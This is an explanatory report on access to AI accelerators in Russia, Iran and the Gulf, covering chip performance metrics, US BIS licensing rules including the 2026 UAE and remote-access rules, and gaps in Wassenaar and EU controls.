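# Access to AI chips in Russia and the Middle East, and the gaps in international controls

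## AI chips, computing power and the states that control their supply

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the calculations used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Almost all of the powerful ones come from a supply chain that runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and since 2022 the US government has restricted who may buy them. Most public debate about these restrictions concerns China, but Russia and Iran face a harsher, near-total embargo. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and their neighbours may buy large numbers of chips with a US licence. Other countries, including Kazakhstan, India and Turkey, matter because goods can pass through them to embargoed buyers or because foreigners can rent time in their data centres.

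### What an accelerator does

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI models, consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. To run the network, a computer multiplies the input by these tables and adds up the results. To train it, the computer does the same with a huge number of examples, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, over and over. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with enough circuits can do many at once.

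An ordinary central processor has relatively few cores, which handle varied instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed to draw pictures for games, has thousands of simpler cores that apply one instruction to many numbers. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, added "tensor cores", which work on whole blocks of numbers. The first version multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Data-centre chips also carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, the accelerator that most estimates use as their unit, lists 80 gigabytes of memory, a transfer rate of 3.35 terabytes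 a second and a power draw of up to 700 watts.

The processors that investigators find in drones and missiles differ from data-centre accelerators. They handle steering, radio signals or camera images and run on little power, and most are cheap parts also used in cars and washing machines. US export rules list ordinary microprocessors in a separate entry, and one of its thresholds is 5 billion operations a second. The H100 does about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its general-purpose cores alone, some 13,000 times that threshold. Some drones carry a small AI module that runs an already trained model to recognise targets. But nobody trains large models on such modules, and a report of "Nvidia chips" in a wrecked drone is no evidence that the drone maker's country has data-centre accelerators.

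Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators joined together, mainly to finish in a reasonable time (calculated below), but also because of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills the memory of 25 H100s before training begins, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. The chips split the work and must exchange results after every step, so a slow connection leaves them idle. Nvidia's own link between H100s moves 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times the rate of the standard connector in the same server. Ten thousand chips scattered over hundreds of offices therefore cannot train a large model as a ten-thousand-chip cluster can, even if they count the same in a national total.

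### Measuring computing power

US rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, set out the formula in its rule of October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) specifies that if a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

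The H100's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but this assumes "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zero and the chip skips them. The rule counts only dense data, which halves the speed to about 989 trillion. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main legal threshold of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

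TPP describes one chip. To describe a training run, analysts count its total operations on numbers with a decimal point, each of which is one FLOP:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for memory and for each other, and because manufacturers quote peak speeds that no chip can sustain. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's figures assume a boosted clock rate, which would soon overheat the chip. For a large, well-run cluster, 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption.

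Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10^25. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip could train GPT-2 in 58 days but would need 1,600 years for GPT-4. Training GPT-4 would take 58 days with 10,000 chips, about 19 months with 1,000, and eight years with 200, which is the number in 25 typical servers. Most smuggled consignments that turn up in court cases or customs records are closer to 200 chips than to 10,000.

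Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold many of the models whose weights anyone can download. A state can't develop leading models with a few dozen of these servers, but they can give its army or intelligence service a useful tool. A small leak of chips therefore matters more if the controls are meant to prevent that use than if they are meant to stop a state from developing leading models.

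Countries own mixtures of chips, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The conversion is inexact, and two honest estimates of the same stock can easily differ by half. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300, Nvidia's strongest chip of 2025, has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. But that ratio uses the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers, which are mostly used for running models. At 16 bits, the B300 is a little over twice as fast. The H200 counts as exactly one H100, even though it has more and faster memory and runs large models better.

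The age of a state's chips also matters. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.43 years. At that pace, a new chip is about four times as fast as one bought three years earlier. A state that stockpiled accelerators before an embargo still has them, but its share of the world's computing power shrinks every year.

### Who controls the supply

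American companies, chiefly Nvidia, AMD and Google, design most of the leading accelerators, using largely American design software. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. American and Japanese firms supply most of the other factory equipment. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the leading designs, some of them on a process it has tailored to Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese with factories in several countries, mount the chips on boards and build the servers.

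A handful of governments can therefore block a buyer if they act together. These states and their partners can be called the supplier coalition. Belfield compares the chain with nuclear trade, where each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chain have one to three. The United States can also use its foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

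In one respect, chips are harder to control than the comparison with nuclear goods suggests, because the bottlenecks all come before a server leaves the factory. After that, it is ordinary freight that many distributors, resellers and data-centre operators can buy and resell. China also makes its own accelerators, though far fewer than Nvidia. The value of the controls depends on Belfield's stated assumption that leading models will keep needing ever more computing power in large, concentrated data centres. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the controls less effective.

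### How the controls developed

The embargo on Russia came before the AI chip rules and, unlike them, was meant to deprive Russian arms makers of electronics. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others cut off electronics in general, including data-centre chips and parts far weaker than any accelerator. Iran had already been under a broad US trade embargo since 1995.

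On 7 October 2022 BIS issued the first controls aimed specifically at AI chips, targeting China. It argued that advanced models could help with surveillance and with designing weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons. A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 on what became the TPP measure and could connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near-copies of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, and sold them legally in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained models on a few thousand H800s and rewrote its software to make up for the slower connections, which suggests that connection speed was a poor test for deciding which chips to control.

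BIS dropped that test in October 2023. From 17 November that year, it controlled any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its connections, as well as weaker chips with a high "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area). The density criterion covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres remained uncontrolled if their TPP was below 4,800. The rule also closed a small gap in the Russia sanctions by ensuring that an exclusion for certain mass-market encryption products did not cover products containing controlled AI chips.

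The same rule extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries in three BIS Country Groups, D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (arms embargoes), except those also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. This brought in the Gulf monarchies, which are in D:4. BIS said it feared that chips would be sent on from the newly covered countries to China. For most of these destinations outside D:5, it adopted a presumption of approval, meaning that it would grant a licence unless it found a reason not to. It adopted a presumption of denial for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a D:5 country such as China or Russia, which included the Dubai branch of a Chinese firm.

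Del Sozzo and colleagues compare Nvidia's B300 with the strongest Nvidia chips under these thresholds, including the H20, which Nvidia designed for export. They calculate that the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the best of these chips. They attribute the limits to a January 2025 regulation, but the TPP and density thresholds date from October 2023. The ratio fell to 3.54 when Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but did not relax controls on Russia or Iran.

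The January 2025 regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), was the most ambitious attempt so far to ration computing power worldwide. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a global licensing regime that sorted countries by perceived risk. The rule barred sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped them for about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It took legal effect on 13 January 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial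 Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

The press release did not repeal the regulation, however. The law firm Pillsbury reads the announcement as a planned rescission that left companies to judge how much risk to take. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that BIS sent the White House a final rule for review on 26 February 2026 that would have rescinded parts of the framework, and had withdrawn it by 13 March. The caps on those 120 countries never operated, so the January 2025 text does not describe what happened in practice in the Gulf.

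### Three positions a state can hold

Russia and Iran are under embargo and cannot lawfully buy leading AI accelerators through normal trade, so they rely on old stock, domestic or Chinese hardware, smuggled goods or rented computing time. Official figures are scarce, and both governments have reason to exaggerate their progress and hide their suppliers.

The Gulf states have money and energy, but their access to AI chips depends on licences that Washington can widen, delay or attach terms to. An announced purchase may be years away from a working data centre, so it is important to distinguish what a government has promised from what BIS has licensed and what has arrived.

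Kazakhstan, India and Turkey can serve as transit or hosting countries for AI chips. Kazakhstan shares a customs union with Russia, while India and Turkey trade with Russia on a large scale and did not join the Western embargo. Their own purchases may be legitimate, but these are hard to distinguish from purchases made on someone else's behalf. The United Arab Emirates is both a licensed buyer and a major global re-export hub.

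An analyst who wants to know how much computing power such a state can command has to ask, in roughly this order:

1. May a given chip lawfully go to Russia, Iran or a Gulf state on a given date?
2. Do the other members of the coalition, and the states outside it, apply the same rules, and where do they differ?
3. How much AI computing power do Russia and Iran have already?
4. Could Chinese or Russian chips take the place of Nvidia's?
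5. What have the Gulf states and Israel received permission to buy, and how much of it has arrived?
6. Which signs show that a consignment is on its way to a forbidden buyer through a third country?
7. How much computing power can a customer rent from abroad without owning a chip?
8. Can anyone check where exported chips are and who uses them?
9. Could a global cap on computing power work, given the answers to the other eight?

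## Deciding whether a chip may lawfully go to Russia, Iran or a Gulf state

BIS changed the destination rules for AI chips twice in the second half of 2026. On 10 July it gave the United Arab Emirates its own regime, and on 19 November it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and went back to requiring licences for a shorter list of countries. An exporter still has to answer the same six questions before shipping a server: whether the US control list covers it, whether US law applies to it, where it is going, who ultimately owns the buyer, what the buyer will use it for and, if it needs a licence, how BIS is likely to decide.

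### The item and the reach of US law

The Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of restricted goods, gives each type of item a code. Code 3A090 covers AI chips and 4A090 covers computers and boards that contain them, so an H100 on its own falls under 3A090 and a server with eight of them under 4A090. Some servers have a different main code because they also encrypt data. BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to those codes for goods that contain a controlled chip, to keep sellers from declaring an AI server as an encryption product and shipping it under looser rules.

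The October 2023 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also revised 3A090. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) describes paragraph 3A090.a as covering the strongest data-centre chips and 3A090.b as covering weaker ones that can still train large AI systems. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips that reach the main TPP threshold of 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7, so it falls under 3A090.a even though its TPP is less than half the main threshold.

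A chip's datasheet is not always enough to classify it, because BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre chips under 3A090.a unless the factory or the packaging company can show otherwise. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule removed two ways of showing this if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country subject to a licence requirement. Such designers now generally need BIS to recognise them as "approved" or "authorized". This matters for embargoed states because a front company could order a chip of its own design from a foreign factory, instead of buying from Nvidia, and describe it as something harmless.

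For chips made abroad, BIS relies on the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(h) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). To fall under the rule, a foreign-made item must be a controlled chip or contain one. It must also be the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips with American machines, so a Taiwanese company that sells an Nvidia server to a customer in Almaty has to follow US rules even if no American takes part in the deal.

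BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* revised section 734.9(h), and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the section's worldwide scope when it repealed most of the rest of the rule. A covered chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a board or server, according to National Law Review. BIS applies US law even to some Chinese accelerators. In May 2025, it issued guidance on how General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing in goods already involved in a violation, applies to them, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS has far less practical than legal reach over these chips, since it can't stop a truck carrying them from China to Russia.

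### Destination, parent company and end use

A country can be in several of BIS's Country Groups at once. For AI chips, the November rule went back to requiring licences for the October 2023 groups, which cover countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6. Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so an ordinary sale there needs no licence based on destination.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the 24 countries that were in D:5 when the rule came out. The Middle Eastern ones are Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen, and the list also includes Libya, Sudan, Russia and Belarus. The United States has no general trade embargo on Iraq or Lebanon, but AI chips for a data centre in Baghdad face the same presumption of denial as chips for one in Tehran. The Gulf monarchies other than the UAE are still in D:4.

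The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, although none of them is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warns that states that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or be moved to a more restrictive Country Group.

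The table shows the legal position as of 19 November 2026. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the presumptions, and National Law Review describes the review for the five added countries.

| Destination or buyer | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 country or Macau, or a buyer anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some weaker chips for China and Macau |
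| D:1 or D:4 country that is not also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| UAE, buyer without approved status | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| UAE, government agency or approved company | No | No application |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case, weighing the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS |
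| Any other country | No | No application |

A buyer whose parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country needs a licence even in a friendly destination. BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 because some companies could have read its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule as covering such buyers. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the licence requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule and was never covered by the promise. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using the chips they already had until further notice, but did not define "bona fide operator".

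In November BIS went further, saying that a chip is "for" a D:5 company if that company buys it, directly or indirectly, even when someone else takes delivery (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS also treats a chip as "for" a company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power from abroad.

Part 744 of the EAR adds licence requirements based on the end use and the buyer. It covers sales that support weapons of mass destruction, certain missiles or military intelligence, and sales to companies on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign parties. The November rule adds sales to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to D:5 companies. Many of these requirements depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller who deliberately avoids asking questions can still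 be liable.

BIS normally shares a licence application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS will probably grant the licence, but it can still refuse, attach conditions or take months to decide. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, and outsiders usually learn of one only when a company or government announces it. An analyst may therefore know that a sale needs a licence without knowing whether the seller has one.

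### The July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the BIS rule published in the Federal Register, moved the UAE from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 to A:5, which includes close US allies. Under most AI chip rules, that move alone would have ended the licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement by naming the UAE in it, then exempted certain recipients.

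The rule exempts all Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The only other exempt entities are G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, its cloud company Core42, and eight American firms with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. The American firms and the government agencies can also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission to import many other sensitive goods without a licence. G42 and Core42 are exempt only for AI chips.

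The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Distributors in between need not be listed, so an unlisted trading company may lawfully handle chips on their way to G42. The end-use rules of part 744 still apply. The entries for approved companies do not limit the number of chips.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Department of Defense, which has a say on ordinary licences, has no stated role. BIS names the applicant's compliance record as a criterion in its passage on Strategic Trade Authorization, but doesn't repeat it for AI chips. BIS promises to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is not on the list.

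BIS approved G42 and Core42, but writes in the preamble that they will have to apply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define that phrase, so a firm might qualify by incorporating in Delaware, moving its headquarters or selling a majority of its shares to Americans. Incorporation alone would do little to change who controls the chips in Abu Dhabi. Moving its headquarters could have effects well outside the UAE, because recipients headquartered in the United States are also exempt from the new licence requirement in Malaysia, Brazil and the other three added countries.

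The preamble also doesn't quite match the regulation, because it implies that the two firms keep their approval if they become American in time. Under a note in the regulation, the approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a firm that has met that condition. An exporter with a delivery due later that month should therefore wait for the notice or a licence rather than rely on a new corporate charter.

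### Six buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer wants to ship one server with eight H100s on 1 December 2026. The server falls under 4A090 and the foreign direct product rule applies, so whether the shipment is lawful depends on the buyer.

A bank in Moscow can't lawfully get the chip. Russia is in Country Group D:5, so BIS presumes denial. Separate sanctions in part 746 of the EAR require a licence to export anything on the Commerce Control List to Russia, and BIS refuses most applications. By the end of 2024 the US Treasury had also put several of Russia's largest banks on its blocking list, which bars Americans from dealing with them. Having the chip delivered to the bank's subsidiary in Dubai or Almaty doesn't help, because the subsidiary still has a Russian parent. An Iranian bank can't lawfully get the chip either, because of the destination, the bank's ownership and the wider US embargo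 on Iran.

G42 in Abu Dhabi can receive the server without a licence, provided that G42 or another approved entity is the end user and no restriction in part 744 applies. If G42 orders the server for an unlisted Emirati hospital that will take it over, the exemption does not apply. An otherwise exempt shipment on 7 April 2027 would also need a licence unless BIS had extended the approval.

An Emirati firm that is not on the list needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, or it can apply for approved status, which would let it buy without licences. State ownership makes no difference. But if the firm's ultimate parent is in Russia, China or Iran, BIS presumes it will deny the licence, so the exporter has to establish who owns the firm first.

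Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, also needs a licence for a server in Riyadh, because Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and has no list of exempt buyers like the Emirati one. Humain's parent is Saudi, so BIS presumes approval. The law treats Humain like an unlisted Emirati firm and less favourably than G42, even though the Saudi and Emirati governments are both close American partners with similar ambitions.

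The data centre in Kazakhstan needs a licence because BIS's country table puts Kazakhstan in D:1. BIS again presumes approval, unless the centre's ultimate parent is Russian. That is generous for a country in a customs union with Russia, since goods cross their shared border without ordinary customs checks. Keeping the chips out of Russia therefore depends heavily on what the exporter finds out about the centre's owners and customers, and on whether BIS attaches conditions to the licence.

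The exporter needs no licence to sell to the buyer in Turkey, because Turkey is in A:5 and in none of the three relevant D groups. The Federal Register text of July confirms that, between May 2025 and November 2026, the regulations still required a licence to export the strongest chips to any country, but BIS enforced this only for the D groups and for buyers with D:5 parents. The repeal has brought the written law into line with that practice. Resale from Turkey to Russia without a licence remains illegal, but no official reviews the sale to Turkey beforehand, so the seller alone judges whether the buyer is genuine.

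A sale to Kazakhstan therefore gets an official review, unlike a sale to Turkey. The November rule added five countries but did little about routes to Russia, since it was, according to A&O Shearman, part of an approach aimed at China and Macau. If BIS found large flows of chips through Turkey, the Secretary of Commerce could designate Turkey in the same way.

### Where the decision goes wrong

Ownership is the easiest fact to hide. The parent test depends on where companies have their headquarters, so its wording may not cover a Dubai trading firm owned by a Russian individual living in Dubai, because the firm has no Russian parent company. Holland & Knight note that BIS now expects exporters to check who controls, as well as who owns, data centres that rent out computing power. But a nominee director or a chain of shell companies can hide both if the exporter sees only the documents the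 buyer supplies.

The Entity List had a similar gap, because a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to companies that listed parties own by half or more, but it suspended the change six weeks later. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the suspension to run from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. An exporter in December 2026 has to check whether BIS has extended the suspension to know whether an unlisted subsidiary is a restricted buyer.

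Resale is a different problem, because the original decision may have been correct. A licence or an approved status identifies the lawful user of a server, but doesn't show who has it a year later. US rules still apply after the chip is exported. Sending it on to another country is a reexport, handing it to another company in the same country is a transfer, and either can need a new licence. The duty to get that licence falls on the reseller, and a reseller in Almaty or Istanbul may have no assets in the United States and no plans to trade with American firms again. GAO notes that the Commerce Department has exclusive responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing the rules. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

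Frequent rule changes cause mistakes even among honest exporters. Under the October 2023 rule, for example, a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could buy AI chips without a licence. From May 2025 it formally needed one, though BIS had said that it would not enforce the requirement. Since 19 November 2026 it has needed one in practice as well, except for shipments already on their way that arrive within 30 days. A supply contract signed in 2024 could have come under all three regimes before its last delivery.

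BIS also sometimes reinterprets how its rules applied in the past. It says its broad reading of sales "for" a D:5 company has always applied, and tells companies that acted otherwise to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers such claims about earlier deals open to challenge. An analyst should therefore be cautious about calling an older shipment lawful or unlawful, particularly if a Chinese or Russian company paid for chips that went to someone else.

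The November rule may not last in its present form either. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but stays open to public comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The firm also doubts that existing law authorises BIS to regulate rented computing power, though that doubt does not extend to the older licence requirements for physical shipments to Russia, Iran or the Gulf.

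### Approving buyers one by one

The UAE list is an example of entity-by-entity approval, in which the government vets a company once and then lets it buy without a licence for each order. The main argument for it is that rules set by country are too crude. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s, and it did not depend on a country's size or how strictly it enforced customs rules. Vetting companies lets BIS favour a well-run data centre in a risky country and reject a dubious trader in a safe one.

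In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme, an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers, to data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report BIS's reasoning that once a data centre met demanding standards of physical security and cybersecurity, exporters could ship to it under one general authorisation. The host government also had to give assurances that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The programme gave buyers a reason to improve their security before any chips arrived, and it left officials more time for unfamiliar buyers. The November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre version, but the general programme for other goods survives.

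Approval also gives Washington continuing leverage. BIS can let G42's status lapse in April 2027 without changing how it treats other Emirati companies, whereas under a country-wide exemption it would have to punish all of them or none.

Critics can point out that a standing exemption approves a company by name, although its owners, managers and customers may later change. An exporter applying for a licence has to describe each transaction, which gives officials a chance to notice that a buyer is ordering more servers than it could use. A standing exemption removes that chance. Saving paperwork is a weak argument for the exemption, because a single order can be worth a large sum and BIS expects the whole Emirati rule, which covers many goods besides chips, to avoid about 50 applications a year.

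Another worry is that three senior officials have discretion over who joins the Emirati list, with no published security standard for AI chips. Their approval gives a company a large commercial advantage over its rivals, and a company they refuse may never learn why. Vetting is weaker still for the Emirati state, because the rule approves every government agency at once. The armed forces receive the same exemption as a civilian ministry, and the text describes no separate assessment of either.

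These objections are stronger against the July rule than against entity approval in general. The 2024 programme tied approval to security standards, and nothing prevents BIS from adding quantity limits or regular reports. According to National Law Review, suppliers that ship to American-owned data centres in Malaysia or Brazil under the November exemption must already send BIS a monthly report of the recipients and the model, number and TPP of the chips. The July rule requires no equivalent monthly report for chips that go to approved entities in the UAE. With one, BIS could at least compare what each company has received with what its data centres can hold.

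## Comparing the controls of other states and finding where they do not match

A customs officer in Frankfurt enforces EU and German law, and one in Istanbul enforces Turkish law. Neither can hold a server just because BIS would have refused it a licence. To find out whether a shipment that breaks US law also breaks local law, an analyst has to go through every country on its route, from the factory and the seller's office to the airport where the freight changes planes, and ask of each:

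1. Does its general control list cover the chip, whatever the destination?
2. If not, do its sanctions forbid delivery to Russia or Iran?
3. Do its rules apply to foreign goods in transit, or to those that a local trader re-exports?
4. Do its customs records describe the goods well enough for anyone to notice them?

A country that restricts chips only through its Russia sanctions usually cannot control sales to the Gulf. No Western government has an embargo on Saudi Arabia, for example, so those sanctions do not cover a server sold to Riyadh.

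### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement maintains the main international list of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes the arrangement as the successor to COCOM, the 17-member committee that coordinated Western technology controls during the Cold War. Unlike COCOM, it has included Russia from the start. Any member can propose an entry. Technical experts negotiate the wording, and the annual plenary in Vienna adopts it only if no member objects. Each government then has to write the entry into its own law and decides which licences to grant.

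Russia alone can therefore keep a new control off the list. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that Russia has blocked several proposed entries and that a growing number of states have responded by adopting those controls on their own. Russia has also held up Montenegro's application to join, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. But expelling a member would also require consensus, so the others would probably have to build a new group.

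The veto hasn't stopped all updates to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed-survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but mentions none on AI chips. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

The Wassenaar list has an older measure for computers, adjusted peak performance, but it counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it trains a model. By Nvidia's specifications, a server with eight H100s does at least 270 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so it scores above 80 even with the lower of the formula's two weights, 0.3. A server with eight of the newer B300s is more powerful for AI, but it does only about 10 trillion and scores 9 at most,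 because Nvidia gave up most of the 64-bit circuits to make room for AI work.

The Arrangement's membership is also a poor match for the chip trade. India and Turkey belong, but China, Israel, Kazakhstan, the Gulf monarchies and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, do not.

### National lists outside the veto

States that wanted the blocked controls adopted them one by one, often with nearly the same wording. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries that did so before the EU. In September 2025 the European Commission added the blocked technologies to the common EU list (WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025)), and the change took effect on 15 November. Lawyers call the new entries the "500 series", after the 5 in their codes (EMSNow's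 *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*).

One of these entries, 3A501.a.16, covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and another, 4A507, covers computers that contain them. The EU (2025) copied the American formula but left out performance density and set the threshold 25% above the American 4,800. Nvidia's A100, its best chip before the H100, does 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. Its L40S has a TPP of about 5,860. Exporting either chip to Kazakhstan requires a US licence, but neither reaches the EU threshold. The same is true of the small, dense chips that BIS controls from a TPP of 1,600.

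The EU text also appears to contain a mistake. It illustrates the threshold of 6,000 with a chip that does 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits, but the second works out at only 4,800. The right figure would be 375 trillion. A dealer who relies on the second example would treat an A100 as controlled, even though its score is below 6,000. The threshold is the operative text, so it probably doesn't cover the A100, but the dealer should ask his licensing office before shipping.

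An H100 is well above both limits. A German company that sells one to Riyadh now needs a licence from the German authorities as well as from BIS. The EU has standing permissions for exports to close partners such as Japan, the United States and Switzerland, but *EU 500-Series Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists no Gulf state among them. Before November 2025, the same sale needed a European licence only if a national list or the older computer entry covered it. BIS had extended its licence requirement to the Gulf in November 2023, so for about two years it was often the only authority that had to approve an AI server leaving Europe for the region.

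Britain's first version of the control, introduced in 2024, copied a test that BIS had dropped a few months earlier. It covered chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (*Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*). The British licensing office said the entry was aimed at chips "most suitable for AI training" and announced new technical parameters (Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025)), which took effect on 20 May 2025 (Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/13* (2025)). On 16 December 2025 Britain moved the control to the EU's entry numbers to keep its rules in line with those in Northern Ireland, where EU controls apply directly (Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025)).

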